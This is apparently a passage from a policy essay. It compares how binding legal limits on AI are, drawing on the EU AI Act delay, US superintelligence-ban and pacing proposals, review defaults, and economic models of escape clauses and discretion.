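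On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the act (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesman said (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). He pointed out that the deadlines were in a legal text, but on 19 November the Commission proposed to change that text.

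Its first version had no fixed starting date. According to *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the rules would have started 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Dickinson and Frazier call this a sunrise clause and recommend it because an agency that lacks the expertise to enforce a rule can provide only the appearance of oversight. The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's data protection bodies, questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. It would also have let the Commission control the date, within limits, by deciding when the standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made the latest permitted dates the fixed starting dates.

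Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council did so on 29 June. The law, known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

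The recitals of European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The legislators also thought the added costs of starting on time outweighed the benefits of keeping the original date. The press release on final adoption, Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the change would give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control, but they worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights.

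The missing standards were a real problem, since a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But some of the governments that voted for the postponement were also responsible for appointing the missing authorities, so they had helped to create the reason for the delay, intentionally or not. The same could easily happen with a frontier AI limit that requires an outside audit, because someone must first write the audit standard and approve the auditors. A government that wanted to escape the limit might only have to delay those steps.

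EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine rights groups, objects that implementation has become "a de facto second legislative arena", in which companies can reopen an argument they lost when the law passed. The groups say the Commission should have handled the delays with guidance and better-funded authorities. They also doubt the claim about legal certainty, because companies must prepare for the rules anyway. A company that believed the Commission in July 2025 and paid to be ready by August 2026 did worse, at least in the short run, than one that waited, and other companies will presumably remember that when they next face an EU deadline.

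The postponement also exempts some systems indefinitely, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start can largely avoid them until their design changes significantly. Under the European Parliament and Council text, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model afterwards. EDRi points out that this gives companies an incentive to rush systems out before December 2027. If a law on frontier models had a similar exemption, a dangerous model released during a postponement could stay legal after the limit began. If the developer had published the model's weights, repealing the exemption later would achieve little.

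The consumer group BEUC warns in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* that the omnibus lets the EU exempt more systems later through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers given to it by legislators. The omnibus does require any such change to keep the overall level of protection the same.

The legislators loosened only some of the rules. They left in place duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes. They also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission had wanted to end the requirement to publicly register systems that companies judge not to be high-risk despite their sensitive uses, but its opponents kept a reduced version of that requirement.

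Colorado has retreated further than the EU. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies, from February 2026, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In an August 2025 special session, the legislature delayed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, it replaced the act with a narrower one that starts in January 2027, so no company ever had to comply with the original.

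### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and the federal deficit

While the EU and Colorado were regulating companies, the US Congress tried in 1985 to bind itself, after years of large deficits that both parties said they wanted to reduce. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings sponsored the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, which President Reagan signed in December. It set a target for the deficit each year, falling from $172 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. From 1987 onwards, the president had to order automatic spending cuts if forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the target. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, though Social Security and several others were exempt. The cuts were deliberately crude, to give both parties a reason to agree on a better budget before the cuts took effect.

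Congress wanted someone independent of the White House to decide when the cuts were due. The budget offices of the White House and Congress would each forecast the deficit, and the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, would settle their differences and specify the cuts. The president would then have to order those cuts. Representative Mike Synar, who had opposed the act, challenged it in court.

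In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled for Synar by seven votes to two. Congress could remove the comptroller general, Charles Bowsher, from office, so under the separation of powers he could not carry out an executive task like deciding the cuts. The ruling invalidated the first round of cuts, worth $11.7 billion, and Congress had to vote for them itself. The act's fallback procedure for such a ruling required Congress to pass the cuts as ordinary legislation, so they were no longer automatic. The ruling still restricts the design of AI limits, because Congress cannot let an official it has the power to remove decide when a developer must stop.

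In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts by giving the decision to the White House budget office. The same law raised the deficit targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
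| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The law judged compliance by a deficit forecast made around the start of each fiscal year. If the deficit later turned out larger, no further cuts followed, so an optimistic forecast was enough to comply. The budget office that now made the deciding forecast worked for a president who generally wanted to avoid cuts to defence.

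By 1990 a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing savings banks had left no realistic chance of meeting the targets. The formula would have required cuts of more than $80 billion for fiscal 1991, which neither party would accept. President George H. W. Bush and Congress agreed instead on the Budget Enforcement Act. It in effect replaced the deficit targets with rules for things Congress directly controlled, limiting annual spending and requiring new tax cuts and benefits to be offset.

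The old law did produce some real cuts, and the threat of more helped get the parties to negotiate in 1987 and 1990. The deficit also fell from about 5 percent of national income in 1985 to under 3 percent in 1989, though economic growth accounts for part of that. But the threat became less believable as the required cuts grew, because everyone could see that Congress would rather change the law. The expected-penalty formula misses this, since it treats the size of a fine and the chance of paying it as independent. Officials might likewise be least willing to collect a fine that would bankrupt one of the country's largest AI companies.

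### Whether a delayed law still binds

Supporters of statutory limits can reply that even a delayed law binds more than a voluntary promise, and the EU case gives this some support. Anthropic alone decided to remove its promise to pause, whereas the Commission needed Parliament and the Council to agree before it could postpone the high-risk rules. This took eight months, and opponents of the change used the time to save parts of the law. The duties will now start in December 2027 unless the legislators act again, while a company's promise has no comparable default.

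But a law can bind a laboratory more than a promise does and still not change its decision. Suppose the fine in the invented example is 12. If the laboratory is sure that the law will stay in force, its expected loss from carrying on is 3 + 6 = 9, and it pauses. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the law will still apply when its case comes up, the expected loss falls to 3 + 3 = 6, and it carries on, even though that is twice the loss it would expect without the law. To make it pause, the fine would have to exceed 20.

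A delay also matters more for some rules than for others. If a legislature postpones a documentation duty for hiring software by 16 months, people lose 16 months of protection, which is serious but limited. If it postpones a limit on training, a developer may build the model that the limit was meant to prevent. Because the leading American developers are so closely matched, several of them could do so within 16 months.

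Kydland and Prescott proposed their two-year wait so that legislators would be less tempted to serve the interests of the moment. The EU gave companies two years to prepare for its first high-risk duties, and Colorado gave them about 21 months. In both places, opponents of the law used the interval to get it changed. A limit that applied at once would give opponents less time to do this. But it would also give companies less time to prepare, and the legislature would have to get the standards written and the auditors approved before passing the law.

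## Limits that would be fixed in law in advance

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, would make companies stop advanced AI development until officials had written the rules. The EU, by contrast, postponed its high-risk duties because the standards were late. Other proposals from 2026 are milder. Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that companies wait two or three months before using a new model to build its successor. OpenAI's plan would have the government test models before release, but without the power to block them.

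### A pause until officials write the rules

Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The House version combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Companies could apparently keep offering models already on the market. But without an exception for safety work, the ban on modifying those models would also stop a developer from retraining one to remove a dangerous flaw.

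The permanent ban applies to artificial superintelligence, which the House bill defines to include AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work and AI that could destroy humanity or strip it of power. The bill also restricts systems that could help create such AI. A developer can estimate beforehand how much computation a training run will use, so it would know whether the pause applied before starting, but it may not learn what a model can do until the model exists. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the plan, Sanders and Casar have the new department supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so they seem to have allowed for someone breaking the ban before anyone notices.

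Only Congress could lift the permanent ban. The pause could end without another vote on AI policy, but Congress would have to fund the department, and the president and Senate would have to put a secretary in charge of it. If any of them did nothing, the pause would continue. The secretary would also adjust the compute threshold every year, and a secretary who disliked the pause might try to raise it far enough to exempt most models.

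People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The sponsors' summary adds a "corporate death penalty" for companies and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies can treat fines as a business expense, but an executive can't treat prison that way. The penalties still depend on federal prosecutors, who work for the president, and the TikTok case showed that a severe penalty matters little when a president tells the Justice Department not to enforce it.

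The sponsors' main argument is that companies have not kept their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology advanced beyond their ability to operate it safely. It says that neither they nor Anthropic took meaningful steps to keep such promises. That overstates the case, since OpenAI had paused some training in August. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, a decision the bill would give to someone else.

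Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter of the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day of the new Congress. President Trump could still veto them. WLRN reports that he has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

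### California's cap on AI research done by AI

A narrower approach is to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. Companies already use AI for part of this work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that using AI for AI research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

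In its recommendations of 18 November for Governor Newsom, a panel of four outside experts proposed giving California the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would do this by limiting how much computing power a company can devote to having AIs do AI research. The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Officials would need those figures to choose a sensible cap.

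The recommendation would not limit companies until officials chose a number and imposed it. It would become a fixed limit in the strict sense only if the legislature wrote into the statute either the number or a duty to set one by a certain date.

Computing power is easier to measure than self-improvement, but a cap would still have to specify which computing it covers. Suppose an engineer asks a model to design an experiment, approves the design and runs it on a thousand chips. If the state counted only the computing the model used to design the experiment, a company could hand most of its research to models and stay under the cap. If the state also counted the thousand chips, the cap would come close to limiting AI research in general, because engineers now use models for nearly everything. Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems.

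Wiblin thinks California is the government best placed to act. He says full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs do essentially all the work of developing their successors, might be possible as early as summer 2027. He also says any limit has to be in place within three to nine months. California doesn't need the president's signature, and companies could not move all their researchers out of the state that quickly. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the plan. Wiblin expects a court challenge to be a bigger risk than a federal law overriding the state's rules.

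His timetable is tight even for a willing legislature. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, but an ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency statute takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both, so they could pass one without Republican votes if they stayed united.

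### A waiting period between models

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams describes the last as safety thresholds that a company would have to meet before advancing its models further. Amodei wants the rules to be a minimum that states can add to, and he opposes broad federal preemption.

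The speed limit is the most specific of the five. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, according to the Turkish translation of the passage in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

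Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. Amodei says the company may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The earlier laboratory example would lead us to expect the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90, because a law would make a company's American rivals wait too. A company could therefore sincerely support a legal wait several times longer than the one it would accept alone.

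The wait would probably slow AI progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because research continues during each wait with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

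Suppose, for illustration, that a company's previous model makes its research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that the new model makes it twice as fast. In a 60-day wait with the old model, the company does the research it could have done in 54 days with the new one, so it loses six days. The loss recurs with every new model and is larger when successive models differ more. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time. Their estimate depends on a forecast that nobody can test yet, and it leaves out any extension of the wait by an agency.

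Several critics also find the outline too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says in comments reported by Common Dreams that it would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to deciding model by model. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so the process could give companies official approval to continue dangerous work. A 90-day wait is useful only if evaluators can learn something decisive in that time. Westover and Sheffield's objection is stronger than Yoon's because a longer wait would not answer it.

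Representative Ro Khanna had already said that Amodei's September essay did not go "nearly far enough". He wants to ban self-improving AI and make companies criminally and civilly liable for what their systems do, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Much of this disagreement is about whether careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei believes it can, which is why a few months of study per model seem worthwhile to him. thezvi complains that he asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Someone who doubts that careful work can make the risks that small has little reason to prefer a slower approach to superintelligence over a ban.

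### Reviews with a deadline

OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published on 2 June 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, to test frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a release whatever it found, and that a developer could ship the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test every release on time. An alarming result might still make a later lawsuit against the developer easier to win.

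Khan identifies a second problem of timing. The blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. Congress can do that with a single sentence of legislation, but some of the federal tests meant to replace those laws do not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and "severe risk", on which several duties depend, is undefined. If Congress overrode the state laws first, companies might spend years under neither set of rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests were in use.

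Anthropic published a different plan eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The comparison implies a strict default, since an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the agency has certified it. A power to block releases is weaker if developers can release a model as long as the regulator has not yet objected. Anyone who turns the plan into a bill will have to choose between these two defaults.

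California ballot initiative 2025-034 would create a seven-member state commission that frontier AI companies would notify of planned increases in their systems' capabilities. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) says the commission could delay an increase only in limited circumstances and subject to set timelines. An increase would therefore apparently go ahead if the commission took no action. The commission could also issue emergency orders and fine a company up to 20 percent of its California revenue for certain violations. Executives could owe up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and some deliberate conduct would carry two to six years in prison.

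The analyst's office reviews an initiative before its sponsors can collect signatures, so its January 2026 analysis is not evidence that the measure reached the ballot. Newsom's panel was still asking the legislature for a similar emergency power after the November election, which suggests that the initiative had not become law.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is stricter about who may deploy a model. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme or pay steep daily fines. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier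 AI*. The secretary therefore could not quietly raise the threshold, as the head of the department proposed by Sanders and Casar might, or quickly lower it if smaller models became dangerous. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start the programme. If it were late, a strict reading of the bill would prevent new deployments, because developers could not yet take part in the required testing.

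### Who pays when the agency is late

| Proposal | What it forbids or delays | Trigger | Who can lift it | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar pause | Training or modifying advanced systems; deploying unreleased ones | 10^25 operations | The new department, once staffed and with rules issued | The pause continues |
| Sanders and Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Superhuman abilities in most fields, or the ability to disempower humanity | Congress | The ban continues |
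| California cap | AI research by AI above a set amount of computing | A decision by the state | The state | There is no cap |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a new model to improve later ones | A significantly more capable frontier model | It expires by itself; an agency can extend it | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| Initiative 2025-034 | Some increases in AI capabilities | A company's notice and a decision to delay | The commission, or the end of the time allowed | The increase apparently goes ahead |
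| OpenAI's blueprint | Release before a federal evaluation | A planned frontier release | CAISI by finishing, or the deadline | The developer may release |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Deployment without joining federal tests | 10^26 operations | The developer, by taking part | Arguably, no new deployment |

The last column matters because new agencies are often late. Suppose a review that should take three months takes ten. If the developer must wait for approval, it loses seven months, even if the model is harmless. If it may release the model after three months, the public is exposed for seven months to a model that nobody has finished testing.

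Let L be the monthly cost of delay to the developer and would-be users, q the chance that the model is dangerous, and H the monthly harm if it is. For each month a review runs over, requiring approval costs L, while letting the release go ahead has an expected cost of qH. Requiring approval is therefore better when qH is greater than L, however long the overrun. If a month's delay costs $500 million and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm a month, requiring approval is better when the chance of danger is above 1 percent. The case for approval is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the harm would then continue after the review ended.

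But the default also affects how late the agency is. If developers can release a model once a deadline passes, they gain by answering questions slowly, and legislators who dislike the review can weaken it by cutting the agency's budget. Developers that need approval have a reason to hand over their documents promptly and to lobby for the agency to have enough staff. Requiring approval can cause delays too, because an official may get more blame for approving a model that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one, and a president who wanted to punish the industry could leave the agency's posts empty.

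The United States has tried both defaults in chemical law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency intervened. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on each new chemical before production could start. The agency has often missed the 90-day deadline since then, and manufacturers complain about the backlog. Slow reviews now delay chemicals that might be safe, instead of letting potentially unsafe ones into production.

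Amodei's waiting period combines the two. It would start automatically, which protects the public if the agency is not ready, but an agency would have to act to extend it. Similarly, under US law, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days and can then proceed unless the antitrust agencies extend the wait by asking for more information. This works best when officials can tell within the first period which cases need a closer look. Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can do this for AI.

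An open-ended pause protects the public best in theory, but it might be the hardest to maintain. If the Senate refused for two years to confirm a secretary, every developer above the threshold and many of their customers would press Congress to end the pause. Congress abandoned the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings targets when the automatic cuts became too painful. A wait of 60 to 90 days would create much less pressure for repeal.

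### Innovation, incumbents and China

Opponents of the Sanders and Casar bill emphasize what people would lose. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in a statement (ITIF 2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to a long pause, since patients cannot recover the time they lose waiting for a discovery, but it is weaker against a short wait. Even under the pause, researchers could keep using released models and train specialized ones below the threshold.

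Other critics distrust the people who would run the system. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He adds that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories keep newcomers out. Thresholds spare small companies at first, but Khan notes that audits and tests work like a tollbooth when a startup reaches the frontier. How much this matters depends on who pays for the audits and tests. Le Pogam's point about officials applies most to the California cap, where officials would choose the number, and least to a fixed wait that is the same for everyone.

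Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Amodei both worry about China, but they draw different conclusions. Amodei rejects a pause partly for that reason, yet his waiting period, like a pause, would bind only American companies. He says US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is right and Chinese developers did not slow down, a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. A year-long pause would use up all of it.

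AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues, however, that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. Sanders and Casar would also direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. An American limit would slow Moonshot too if it got that close by learning from American models, but could put it ahead if it relied mostly on its own research.

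## Rules, discretion and escape clauses in formal models

Only Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose, even if the country needed a banned system in a crisis. Kydland and Prescott favoured fixed rules, and later economists asked how much room a rule should leave for exceptions. Most of them wrote about central banks, which have a similar problem. A promise of low inflation is useful only if people believe it, yet a bank that never breaks that promise can't do much about a severe recession.

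A common answer is an *escape clause*, which lets officials depart from a rule in stated circumstances, usually with some penalty for whoever invokes it.

### A limit that officials can suspend at a price

Suppose a statute limits AI training. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of a crisis in which suspending the limit would benefit society by 100, in arbitrary units. In calm years, suspension would harm society by 20, because developers would build something dangerous. But suspension would also give the government a private gain of 5, such as good economic news before an election.

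If nobody can suspend the limit, society loses 100 in a crisis and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 a year. If officials can suspend it freely, they do so in every crisis, as they should, but also in every calm year, because they gain 5 and other people bear the harm. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 20 = 19 a year, nearly four times the loss under the strict rule, even though these officials never misjudge a crisis.

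Now suppose each suspension imposes a loss of 10 on both the officials and society, perhaps because it sets off a long and disruptive public inquiry. Officials won't accept a loss of 10 to gain 5, so they leave the limit alone in calm years. In a crisis they suspend it, provided they care about the 100 as much as the public does. The expected loss falls to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

This works because a cost of 10 is more than officials gain by abusing the clause but less than they gain by using it properly. If the cost were 4, they would suspend the limit every year, and society would bear the cost as well as the harm. If it were above 100, nobody would use the clause.

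Officials can also make honest mistakes. Let *f* be the probability that they mistake a calm year for a crisis. Each mistake costs society 30, made up of the harm of 20 and the cost of 10, so the expected loss becomes

0.5 + 0.95 × 30 × *f* = 0.5 + 28.5*f*.

The clause beats the strict rule when this is below 5, which requires *f* to be below about 0.16. At that error rate, officials would suspend the limit by mistake in 15 percent of years and correctly in 5 percent, so three out of four suspensions would be mistakes. An escape clause can therefore be worth having even if most suspensions are mistakes, because each correct one reduces society's loss by 90 and each mistake adds only 30. That conclusion depends heavily on the low figure for mistakes.

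### Overriding a rule at a fixed cost

The best-known model of such a clause is in Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. People then expect lower inflation, but the banker does too little to soften recessions. In Lohmann's solution, the government can dismiss the banker but suffers a loss if it does. After an ordinary shock, that loss would outweigh the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. After an extreme shock, the benefit would be greater, and the banker, who can foresee this, gives way just enough to keep the job. The government gets a flexible response in the worst cases without dismissing anyone.

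Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, works through a similar decision for a government that has fixed its exchange rate and can change it at a cost. In slightly simplified notation, the government wants to minimize

L = (π − πᵉ − K − u)² + aπ².

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation workers expected when they agreed their wages. K is how far employment normally falls short of the government's target, u is an unexpected shock that lowers employment further, and a is the weight the government puts on avoiding inflation. Inflation above what workers expected makes labour cheaper, so firms hire more people.

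If the government keeps to the rule, π is zero and the loss is (πᵉ + K + u)². If it breaks the rule, it chooses the inflation rate that minimizes L, which reduces the loss to a/(1 + a) times that amount. It therefore breaks the rule when the saving exceeds the cost of doing so, c:

(πᵉ + K + u)² / (1 + a) > c.

For example, let K be 1, a be 2 and c be 3. If workers expect no inflation, the government keeps to the rule unless the shock is larger than 2, but if they expect inflation of 1, a shock larger than 1 is enough to make it break the rule. (A large enough boom would also make it break the rule, in the other direction.)

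Expectations can therefore defeat the purpose of the clause. If people think the government will invoke it readily, they demand higher wages in advance. Employment then falls unless the government does invoke it, so their prediction can come true. Obstfeld found that the same clause, with the same penalty for invoking it, can lead to the best available outcome or to one far worse than a rule with no exceptions.

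A limit on AI training could fail in the same way. Suppose the government's private gain from suspending the limit in a calm year is 5 if companies have obeyed it, but 12 if they have built data centres for the forbidden training runs and would have to leave them idle. If suspension costs officials 10 and companies expect the limit to hold, they don't build, and it holds. If companies expect a suspension, they build, and officials suspend the limit because the gain of 12 exceeds the cost. Officials then suspend it every year, and society's expected loss is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 10 = 29, which is worse than under full discretion. A cost of 15 would prevent this second outcome.

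Obstfeld argues that the policymaker, not the public, should bear the cost of invoking the clause, for example through a salary cut that goes back into the government's budget. If the 10 in the AI example were a personal penalty like this, society would lose only the 20 from each mistake. The expected loss would be 19*f*, and the clause would beat the strict rule until *f* reached about 0.26. But a personal penalty could also deter officials from acting in a real crisis. An official who would personally gain only 8 from ending a crisis would not accept a penalty of 10 to do it, however much the public needed it.

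### Caps on discretion

An escape clause is one way to make a rule flexible, but the case for any flexibility depends on officials knowing something that legislators could not have written into the rule. The economist Patrick Kehoe makes this point in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, where he says that if a central bank has no special knowledge, society can simply tell it what to do.

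Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, consider a central bank that has information about the state of the economy that nobody else can confirm, and is tempted to stimulate the economy with unexpected inflation. They show that the best arrangement is for the legislature to set a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose freely below it. The bank should have less freedom as the temptation grows relative to the importance of its private information. If the temptation is severe and the information unimportant, it should have none.

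Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar result for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Let s be spending now and k be savings. Beforehand, the person wants to maximize the average value of

θU(s) + W(k),

where U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ measures how urgent spending turns out to be. When the time comes, the person instead maximizes

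θU(s) + βW(k),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to neglect the future. Only the person ever learns θ, so no bank or law can allow extra spending just when θ is high.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, and that for many distributions of θ a simple minimum is the whole plan. When the minimum binds in only some cases, it does so above a cut-off, θ\*, which satisfies

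θ\*/β = the average of θ over all cases at or above θ\*.

The left-hand side is the urgency that a tempted person with need θ\* appears to have. At the cut-off, this exaggerated urgency equals the average true urgency of everyone the minimum constrains. Suppose, for illustration, that θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The minimum then binds in 27 percent of cases if β is 0.9, in 69 percent if β is 0.7, and in all cases once β falls to 0.5.

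Amador and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to a government that values spending more than its citizens do. It could also apply to an official who can loosen an AI limit and who gives the later risks only 70 percent of their proper weight. The statute would then let the official loosen the limit only up to a fixed cap, such as training runs of twice the normal threshold.

A cap gives officials freedom in mild cases and none in the most urgent ones. This is nearly the opposite of Lohmann's rule, which holds in mild cases and gives way in extreme ones. The designs differ because a cap cannot distinguish a real emergency from an exaggerated one. An official who asks for an enormous exception may be asking for more than any possible crisis would justify, so the legislature does better to treat all the largest requests alike. In Lohmann's model, officials face a penalty for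 overriding the rule, so they do it only when the stakes are high enough.

Ambrus and Egorov (2013) showed in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* that the best plan can include such a cost, even though it benefits nobody, when there are only two possible levels of urgency. This corrected an error by Amador and colleagues, who had concluded that the cost is never needed with two levels. Ambrus and Egorov also showed that with many levels, the cost can fall on the most urgent case. These results give some support to the escape clause in the AI example, which has two kinds of year and imposes a cost on officials in the more urgent one.

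### Checking the emergency first

A legislature may be able to do better than either a cap or a fixed cost if someone can check whether the emergency is real. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study an official who is better informed than the legislature but always wants to go further than the facts justify. The legislature can learn the facts at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The official acts freely up to the threshold, but must request a check to go beyond it and may then do what the facts justify.

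Suppose officials may raise a limit on training computation by up to 20 percent on their own authority, or request a check that sets the increase at what the crisis justifies. They always want 10 percentage points more than the crisis justifies. If a crisis justifies 15 percent, they want 25, and they take 20 without a check because a check would give them only 15. If a crisis justifies 40 percent, they want 50, and they request a check because 40 is much closer to 50 than 20 is. A check always leaves them 10 points short of what they want, so they request one only when the 20 percent threshold would leave them further short. This happens exactly when the crisis justifies more than 20 percent. Officials therefore identify the serious cases themselves, which saves the expense of checking the rest.

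Checks can also make an escape clause worthwhile when officials use it too carelessly. Suppose that in the first example officials mistake 20 percent of calm years for crises. The expected loss is 6.2, so the strict rule is better. Now add a review that adds 4 to the loss per request, approves every request made in a real crisis and catches nine mistakes in ten. Officials request a review in 24 percent of years, which adds an average of 0.96 a year. The remaining mistakes add 0.57 and the correct suspensions 0.5, so the expected loss is about 2. But if the review takes so long that it destroys 60 of the 100 that a suspension in a crisis was worth, the expected loss rises to about 5 and the advantage over the strict rule disappears.

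Halac and Yared find that when checks take substantial resources, the legislature may do best to check only medium-sized departures from the rule and allow small and large ones unchecked. They reason that an official in a mild crisis will not misuse permission for a very large departure, because it would go further than even that official wants. Relying on this for AI would be reckless, because an official who wanted larger departures than the legislature had assumed could approve the most dangerous projects without any check.

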